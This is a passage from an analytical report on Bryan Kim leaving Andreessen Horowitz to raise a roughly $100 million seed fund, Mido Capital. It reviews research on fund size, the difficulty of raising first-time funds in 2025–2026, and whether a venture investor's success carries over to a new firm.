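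A small fund does not have to beat large firms at every stage, because it gains when they invest in its companies at high prices in the next round. In the first half of 2026, the median company raising a Series A was valued at $64 million before the new money, about three times the median seed company's value after its round. Many seed companies never raise a Series A, so Mido should expect a smaller gain on average. Kim's former firm, a16z, could invest in later rounds of Mido's companies as well as compete with Mido, and Kim knows the people who would make that decision.

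### What research says about fund size

The best-known academic study, Kaplan and Schoar's *Private Equity Performance* (2005), covers 746 funds that had largely finished paying out by 2001. Of these, 577 were venture funds, and the rest bought established companies with borrowed money. The funds and their limited partners reported their results voluntarily, so poor performers are probably underrepresented.

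Kaplan and Schoar's main measure compares what limited partners received with what they would have had from putting the same money into the S&P 500 index on the same dates. A score above 1 means the fund did better than the index. In their example, a fund invests $50 million in March 1997 and returns $100 million in March 2000. The index would have produced $103.5 million, so the fund scores 0.97 even though it doubled the money.

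They found that larger funds tended to do better than smaller ones. The average venture fund returned less than the S&P 500 when all funds counted equally, but more when funds were weighted by size. That seems to favor large firms, but it does not show that the extra money caused the higher returns. Good investors find it easier to raise large funds, so some of the difference may come from who was running them.

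Comparing funds from the same firm avoids part of this problem. When Kaplan and Schoar did that, the relationship reversed. A fund 50% larger than usual for its firm scored about 0.07 lower against the index, or 1.5 to 2 percentage points less in annual return.

Rossi (2018), in *Decreasing Returns or Reversion to the Mean?*, argues that luck explains most of this apparent harm. Suppose two equally good firms can each expect to earn 15% a year. One gets lucky and earns 30%, so investors give it a fund two and a half times as large. The other earns 15% and raises the same amount as before. If both earn 15% the next time, the first firm appears to have halved its return by growing, although fund size had no effect.

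To measure the illusion, Rossi simulated funds whose returns did not depend on size. The simulated firms, like real ones, raised larger funds after good results. Growth still appeared to hurt returns, by about 80% as much as in the real data. For a venture firm that made its fund two and a half times as large, the expected fall in annual return was 5.4 percentage points before the correction and 0.9 points after it, too small to distinguish from zero.

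Rossi studied funds that started between 1969 and 2011, and he warns that his finding applies only to the sizes and growth rates that firms had tried by then. Many successful venture firms deliberately limited the size of their funds, perhaps because they knew that growing further would hurt returns. A16z is well outside the range Rossi studied. Its defenders can cite his result against the idea that growth always reduces returns, but it is weak evidence that a firm can raise $20 billion in a year without harm. The venture funds in Kaplan and Schoar's sample were even smaller, averaging about $103 million in 1990 prices, or roughly $250 million today.

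In newer industry figures, small funds mostly do better. The venture firm Santé Ventures studied funds raised from 1979 to 2018 and found that those under $350 million were 50% more likely than those over $750 million to return 2.5 times investors' money, Axios reported in *Smaller venture funds continue to outperform the largest ones* (2023). Santé put the best size at $200 million to $350 million, two to three and a half times Mido's target. As a venture firm, Santé has an interest in which sizes look best, and its comparison does not separate the effect of a fund's size from that of its managers.

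Carta's data seem even more favorable to small funds at first. Walker (2025), in *Small VC Funds Outperform Larger Ones After 8 Years*, found that among the best-performing funds, those with $1 million to $10 million had the highest multiples. Carta's *Do Small Venture Funds Outperform Larger Ones* compared 1,201 American funds and also found that the top tenth of funds under $25 million usually outperformed the top tenth of those with $100 million to $250 million. But the cash the funds had actually paid out varied much more.

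However, Mido would be large compared with the funds in Carta's *VC Fund Performance* (2026), since about 89% of those 2,775 funds have less than $100 million. The report's comparisons suggest that a $10 million fund may beat a $100 million one, but they don't test whether a $100 million fund beats a $1.7 billion one. Very small funds also tend to own fewer companies, so their returns probably vary more. Greater variation raises the best returns even if the typical fund is no better, and a limited partner cannot know in advance which funds will be in the top tenth.

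Together, the studies give limited partners little reason to choose or reject Mido because of its size. Funds of every size have good and bad managers, and luck can easily hide a moderate effect of fund size.

### Raising a small fund in 2025 and 2026

New managers found it unusually hard to raise money in both years. The table combines PitchBook and NVCA's annual totals with NVCA (2026) figures for the first nine months of 2026.

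| US venture funds | 2022 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised by all funds | $222.4 billion | $74.9 billion | $108.5 billion |
| Raised by first-time funds | $19.4 billion | $11.4 billion | About $4.9 billion |
| Number of first-time funds | 479 | 146 | 81 |
| Average first-time fund | $41 million | $78 million | $60 million |

Total fundraising recovered in 2026, but most of the money went to a few firms. Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Founders Fund raised 48% of the total in the first half. Through September, funds of $500 million or more raised 78% of the total but were only 6% of the funds that closed.

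Fundraising by funds smaller than $1 billion held steady at a low level while the giants grew, so the giants did not necessarily take money away from everyone else. These smaller funds raised about $23 billion in the first half of 2026, close to half their total for 2025. First-time funds, however, were on course by September to raise over 40% less than in 2025.

NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026) attributes the shortage to a lack of exits. When few companies are sold or go public, limited partners get little cash back and have less to commit to new funds. PitchBook and NVCA add that limited partners give what they have to managers they already trust. The SpaceX listing will help some limited partners, but many hold no SpaceX shares, and those who do have to wait until their funds can sell.

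Small funds are also too much work for large institutions. Rafi Aviav of the asset manager WisdomTree points out in Riley's *Team8 finds institutional money for small venture funds at a post-dot-com low* (2026) that checking and monitoring a fund takes about the same work whatever the size of the investment. Funds under $50 million received only 6% of the money that limited partners committed worldwide in 2025, the lowest share since the dot-com crash.

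Mido's target puts it in a better position than most first funds to attract institutions. The median first-time early-stage fund raised about $20 million, according to the same research, so a $10 million investment from a pension fund would make up half of it, compared with a tenth of a $100 million fund. But institutions provide only about a third of the money in a manager's first fund. If that held for Mido, Kim would need around $67 million from wealthy individuals, family offices and programs that specialize in new managers.

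Kim's background should help. PitchBook and NVCA say many of the new managers still raising money came from well-known firms or have long experience as investors or operators. They attribute the decline in first funds more to cautious limited partners than to a lack of credible people.

Some sources dispute that new managers are struggling. Decile Group's *Has the fundraising downturn narrative been wrong all along?* calls 2025 a solid year for them and reports that almost 90% of commitments in the first half of 2026 went to funds below $15 million. Decile sells services to new fund managers, and its figures seem to come mostly from very small funds, so they are of little use for judging a $100 million raise. Carta's sample also suggests a recovery, with 2026 on pace for the most new funds since 2022. PitchBook counts American funds only after their final closing, so a recovery may take longer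 to appear in its data.

Several funds with a similar focus did raise money. Boldstart closed its $250 million AI fund in July 2025, and AlleyCorp closed its $335 million fund a year later. Boldstart had already raised nine funds, and AlleyCorp had raised $250 million from outside investors in 2024. 224 Ventures is new and has more than $100 million, but Yann LeCun is involved with it.

Evertrue Capital is closer to Mido in one respect, because its founder, Yvonne Bajela, also left a partner's job to start it. In November 2026 she closed a $17 million first fund for very young AI companies in the UK and Europe, after investors offered more than she planned to raise (Dina, 2026, *Yvonne Bajela closes $17M debut pre-seed fund Evertrue Capital*). Her former firm, Phoenix Court, was one of the investors. It is not known whether a16z will invest in Mido, but a commitment would probably reassure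 other investors, because people at a16z have seen Kim's full record.

The median American venture fund that closed in 2025 took 15.1 months to raise. If Kim began in July 2026, he would finish in October 2027 at that pace. The median fell to 6.4 months in the first half of 2026, but PitchBook and NVCA think this is mainly because only the funds in greatest demand were closing.

Kim could also raise a smaller fund. On the terms in the illustration, a $50 million fund would need its successful companies to be worth only $3.5 billion combined if it held 5% of each. But the $40 million it had to invest would buy about 13 median seed rounds instead of 26, giving him half as many chances to find the one company whose returns cover the other investments.

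## Whether an investor's success carries over to a new firm

Mido's limited partners would be investing in Kim without a16z. He should be able to repeat much of his record if it came mostly from his own judgment and from founders who trusted him, but he may struggle to if founders were mostly choosing a famous firm that could invest far more later.

### The case for the firm and the case for the person

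Martin Casado, who leads a16z's infrastructure team, argued in August 2026 that modern venture investing does not rest on individual decisions. The acquisitions of Cursor and OpenRouter, both backed by his team, had just come four days apart. OpenRouter had returned more than 50 times its cost in two years, and investors were maneuvering for credit. Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, quotes him calling individual claims to deals "a historical relic". Casado said he had done almost 200 deals and could not think of one he had done without essential help from others in finding, choosing or checking the company, or closing the deal.

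A16z gains if founders and limited partners believe this, because a departing partner then takes little of value with them. Casado's experience also proves less than he wants it to, because one investor can consistently outperform another with the same colleagues, even if those colleagues are essential to every deal.

The rival view is that founders choose the investor rather than the firm. In *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018) point out that founders often want a particular partner on their board, and that venture capital relationships connect people more than firms. Upstarts Media's *Meet The DJing a16z Alum Who Raised $30M For New VC Firm* reports that established a16z investors can approve checks by themselves, while a more junior one, Sumeet Singh, often had to persuade two or three teams.

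Kim's best-known deal, ElevenLabs, offers some evidence for both his own skill and the firm's help. He rushed to London to win the deal, leaving little time for a committee to review it, though colleagues may have approved it during his flight. The tip came from the founder of Captions, but Kim represented a16z on that company's board, so it may have reached him partly through the firm. He was one of three people who signed a16z's announcement, and he became only a board observer at ElevenLabs. A $100 million fund could not have promised the money that a16z put into later rounds.

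Still, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross co-led the same Series A with no large firm behind them. ElevenLabs was evidently willing to take money from well-known individuals, although Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, was much better known than Kim.

### Partners who change firms

An investor's skill is hard to separate from her firm's contribution while she stays at one firm. Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (2015), used data that follow individual investors as they move between firms. For example, a partner might leave a firm where 30% of investments succeed for one where 15% do. If her own rate stays near 30%, the skill was probably hers, but if it drops to 15%, the first firm was probably responsible. One move proves little because luck affects both rates, but with many moves, researchers can estimate how much the investor and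 the firm each contribute.

Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that the partner matters two to five times as much as the firm in explaining performance. They also found that partners investing at the same firm at the same time differed in skill, which is the best evidence against Casado's view because the firm's shared name and staff can't easily explain those differences.

Even so, a partner's results are not easy to predict. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) cites an estimate from the same research that the identity of the investor on a startup's board accounts for 12% of the variation in whether startups go public. If the two-to-five ratio applies to that measure, the firm accounts for roughly 2% to 6%. That would leave more than four-fifths to other factors, such as the startup itself, its market and luck.

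The finding also applies only partly to someone founding a firm. A partner who moves between established firms has money, colleagues and a known name before and after the move, so the study mainly measures how much established firms differ from each other. If they all helped their partners a lot, but about equally, the firm effect would look small. Kim is giving up that help, and Mido would have to replace it with a much smaller budget.

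Another problem is that a study crediting only directors would count Partiful and Captions for Kim but leave out ElevenLabs and Function Health, where he was an observer. Jackson and Strebulaev partly avoid this by also collecting deals from investors' biographies on old versions of firms' websites. But a biography shows which deals a firm let someone claim, which is what Casado objects to.

In *Irreplaceable Venture Capitalists*, Ewens and Sosyura (2023) studied startups after a venture investor on their board died. Deaths give a cleaner comparison than job changes, because investors often change jobs for reasons connected with their results. The startups became more likely to fail and less likely to go public, and those that raised further money attracted a narrower group of investors, though recruitment did not suffer. The harm lasted even after the venture firm sent a replacement.

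So the individual seems to matter after the investment as well as before it, particularly in raising later rounds. That favors Kim if he was helping his companies in this way. But the evidence concerns investors who sat on the boards of startups they already knew, so it can't show whether he would find equally good startups at Mido.

### How one success can bring the next

An investor's first big winner can improve later results even if it was mostly luck. Nanda and colleagues examined 46,013 investments that American venture firms made from 1961 to 2008 (IESE, 2019). About 20% ended in a stock market listing. For each additional listing among a firm's first ten investments, the listing rate on all its later investments was about 1.6 percentage points higher. When the researchers compared only investments in the same year, state, industry and stage, the difference fell to about 0.8 points.

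They then tested whether the early winners had picked better companies or had been in a better market. For each firm, they looked at startups it had not backed but that resembled its first ten investments in place, time, industry and stage. The success of those startups predicted the firm's later results about as well as its own early success did. A firm that invested in a booming industry therefore kept an advantage for years without having chosen better companies than its rivals. When such firms entered industries or regions new to them, they were no better than other firms at finding the promising ones.

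Firms with early successes did change the deals they took part in, joining larger groups of investors, putting in more money and investing less often in a startup's first round. These changes account for 57% to 74% of the advantage that remained in the like-for-like comparison. The advantage had mostly disappeared by a firm's 60th company, which an average firm reaches in about its third or fourth fund.

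Nanda and colleagues quote Chris Dixon, a partner at a16z, who similarly attributes about 10% of success in venture capital to picking companies and 90% to finding the right deals and having founders choose "your firm". His figures are a guess, and they don't show how much of the 90% would follow a partner who left.

These results are mixed for Kim. He backed ElevenLabs in 2023, just as AI was becoming the best place to invest, so timing may explain much of his success. But the deal could still help him win others, because founders can't easily tell luck from skill either. Nanda and colleagues think partners probably keep their access to deals when they start their own funds, but they could not test this because their data did not identify who led each investment.

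Mido's size would also limit how much Kim could use that access. The successful firms in the study shifted toward later rounds, where it is easier to see which startups are doing well, while Mido will have to invest mostly at seed.

Jackson and Strebulaev provide newer evidence that fame itself brings better deals. They built a dataset of more than 100,000 people at American venture firms from 1996 to 2025, about 37,000 of them investment professionals. They then reconstructed the Midas List, Forbes's annual ranking of 100 venture investors, and compared investors who narrowly made it with those who narrowly missed it. Over the next few years, those who made the list had about 0.13 more successful new investments each, or roughly one extra success for every eight people. Investments they already held did no better. Jackson and Strebulaev conclude that the publicity mainly helped them get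 into good startups, since making the list is unlikely to improve anyone's judgment of companies.

The Midas List ranks people, which supports the idea that a reputation can belong to an individual. But most of the investors on it presumably still worked at the firms where they had earned their reputations, so a founder impressed by the ranking could also rely on the firm.

Skill also seems to matter in the same dataset. Investors with five earlier successes were about 7 percentage points more likely to succeed with their next investment, 47% above the average rate. The top 5% of investors produced about 90% of profits, and only 38% of those who had made any investment were ever credited with a successful one. People who had worked in technology or investment banking, or who had an MBA from a top school, tended to have more successes over a career, and Kim has all three credentials. But individual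 investments by people with MBAs were slightly less likely to succeed, so these credentials are a poor reason to back him.

### How first funds perform

The evidence is less clear for new firms than for individual investors. *Establishing a Case for Emerging Managers*, a PitchBook report (Carmean, Hu and colleagues, 2024), compared American firms on their first three funds with firms that had raised at least four. In every group of years from 1997 on, the newer venture firms had the higher median annual return. The gap was widest for funds started between 2010 and 2014, at 4.5 percentage points.

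A second, less favorable comparison in the report measures funds started between 2000 and 2018 against others from the same year. The best tenth of newer firms beat that benchmark by at least 15.9 points a year, compared with 12.3 for the main funds of established firms. But the established firms had the better median, and their weak funds did much less badly. Newer firms are therefore the better choice for a limited partner who can pick the best new managers, but picking new managers at random adds risk for an uncertain gain.

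Neither comparison separates first funds from later ones. Managers who do very badly with a first fund often never raise a second, so the "new" group includes extra funds from those who did well enough to continue. In the report, specialists also tended to beat generalists among both new and established firms. That would help Mido if it stays with consumer AI, but less if Kim often uses his freedom to invest in "other startups".

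Carmean and colleagues also looked at 21 investors who had left venture firms and raised their own funds. Their former firms had tended to outperform. This shows that people from successful firms can raise money, perhaps because limited partners assume the success will continue. It is not evidence that their new funds did well.

Fuchs (2017) tested both parts of that assumption in *The First-Time in Private Equity*, although for buyout funds, which buy controlling stakes in mature companies. The study covers 322 first funds and their 767 founding partners. Each partner with relevant experience was associated with about 18% more money raised, and experience at a prestigious employer with 32% more. But the funds with more experienced managers did not earn higher returns.

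Fuchs had return figures for only about half the funds, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Buyout returns also depend less on a few extreme successes than venture capital returns do. But the study excluded teams that left a firm together and took existing investments or investors with them, so the remaining funds are more like Mido, as far as anyone knows. The study is a useful warning that a16z's name may help Kim raise his fund without improving its returns.

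Researchers disagree about whether first funds earn lower returns than later ones. Fuchs notes that Kaplan and Schoar found that they do, while other studies found the opposite. Limited partners therefore have no reliable average to apply to Mido, and a single manager's returns could be far from any average.

### Investors who left a16z to start firms

Famous examples are a bad guide to what usually happens because investors who leave a large firm and fail get little attention. The table therefore includes everyone Upstarts Media names as having left a16z to found a firm, whatever the result, plus Katie Haun, who did the same a few years earlier. A dash means Upstarts Media gives no amount.

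| Investor | New firm or plan | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| Katie Haun | Haun Ventures, for crypto | $1.5 billion in 2022 |
| Kristina Shen | Chemistry, with partners from two other firms | $350 million in 2024 |
| Sumeet Singh | Worldbuild, for very young startups | $30 million |
| Anj Midha | AMP, a computing company with its own venture fund | — |
| Vijay Pande | VZVC | — |
| Arianna Simpson | Seed investing in crypto and other technology | — |
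| Satish Talluri | An unannounced fund for AI infrastructure | — |
| Michelle Volz | Her own firm | — |
| Bryan Kim | Mido Capital | Target of about $100 million |

The rule does not fully remove the bias, because Upstarts Media compiled its list by asking around and probably missed people who tried to raise a fund and quietly gave up.

Haun had much more authority at a16z than Kim did. She was a general partner and had started its first crypto fund with Dixon in 2018. When she announced her departure in late 2021, a16z's crypto funds held roughly $3.1 billion, according to Blockworks' *a16z General Partner Kathryn Haun to Start Own Crypto Fund*. She then raised 15 times as much as Kim is seeking, near the top of a boom. Her fundraising is good evidence that limited partners will follow a prominent investor to a new firm, but it doesn't show what returns she earned.

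Singh is closer to Kim in rank, and his example shows how relationships can carry over to a new firm. At a16z, he researched opportunities and brought them to more senior partners. Worldbuild has invested in four companies whose founders he had backed before. One is Browserbase, whose founder, Paul Klein, had an earlier startup in which Singh invested his own money. Singh's limited partners include a university endowment and several large venture firms.

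Singh first backed SF Compute, another of his companies, personally, before starting Worldbuild. When it had trouble raising a Series A, he helped its co-founder rework the pitch and introduced him to Wing Venture Capital, which co-led a $40 million round in November 2025. The round suggests that Singh is useful to founders, but it is not yet known to have returned any cash to his limited partners.

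Kim's target is not unusual for someone leaving a large firm. Keenable's *Since 2024, 19 partners walked out of Sequoia, a16z, Index and peers* (2026), an automatically generated list that may contain errors, lists 13 new funds announced by August 2026. The largest that had secured money were Evantic, at $355 million, and Shen's Chemistry. Relentless, started by a former Index Ventures partner, raised $80 million, and Benchstrength, from General Catalyst, raised $62 million. Sequoia backed Evantic, whose founder had been a Sequoia partner.

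Stephanie Zhan began a fund in October 2026 while staying at Sequoia. The rule does not apply to her because she has not left, and success with the fund would not show how she would do without Sequoia's name.

It is too early to judge any of these investors by their returns. New funds usually show losses at first because fees come out before the investments gain value. Carta reports that by the end of 2025, only just over half of the funds started in 2020 had paid anything back to their limited partners. Haun's first funds date from 2022 and Worldbuild from 2025, so they have so far shown only that they can raise money and win deals.

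Investors' reasons for leaving a firm don't show how much of their success was their own either, because an investor may be right to feel underpaid and still depend heavily on the firm. Former a16z investors told Upstarts Media that they wanted to invest faster, with less internal politics, and to keep more of the gains. One said that "you will never be poor at a16z" but that getting very rich was harder. Axios' *It's a bad time to launch first-time funds* (2025) describes a survey in which 38% of limited partners expected the number of new managers to grow over the next three to five years. Many blamed firms for failing to nurture their own talent, which Axios interpreted as mostly a complaint about pay.

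### What a16z keeps

a16z keeps its ElevenLabs shares and may also keep some access to the people who leave. Haun kept her board seats and continued managing the existing crypto portfolio as a "board partner". Chan (2024) announced in *A Personal Update* that she was stepping back as a general partner on the consumer side after 12 years and would also keep all her board seats and companies. Both were more senior than Kim, who may not have received the same arrangement.

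Fuchs cites research showing that private equity firms find it harder to raise money after partners leave. There is no sign of that at a16z, which enlarged its growth fund four months after Kim announced his exit. Kim was one of many investors there, and the firm's founders are still in charge.

Josh Elman, whom a16z hired in June for consumer investing, is a partner, as Kim was. He had helped build Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Robinhood, and had worked with Musical.ly. In his first post for a16z, Elman presents this history as his qualification for the job. The firm evidently thinks an individual's experience is useful in a new setting, which is in tension with Casado's dismissal of individual credit.

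Elman is looking for many of the same startups as Kim. He expects AI to change how people shop, travel, manage money and keep in touch, and he thinks users who grew up with Roblox and Minecraft will want to build and customize their own apps. He also thinks the software and personal context around a model now matter more than the model, which leaves room for startups that use other companies' models. But he puts more weight on patience than Kim did in his essay on momentum, writing that "worlds take time" and offering to help founders turn an early spark into a lasting product.

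A consumer founder may soon have to choose between Kim and Elman. Kim can offer his experience with ElevenLabs and much of his attention, while Elman can offer a longer history with consumer companies, plus a16z's staff and its money for later rounds. If good founders still choose Kim at a similar price, that would be better evidence of a personal following than anything he did at a16z.
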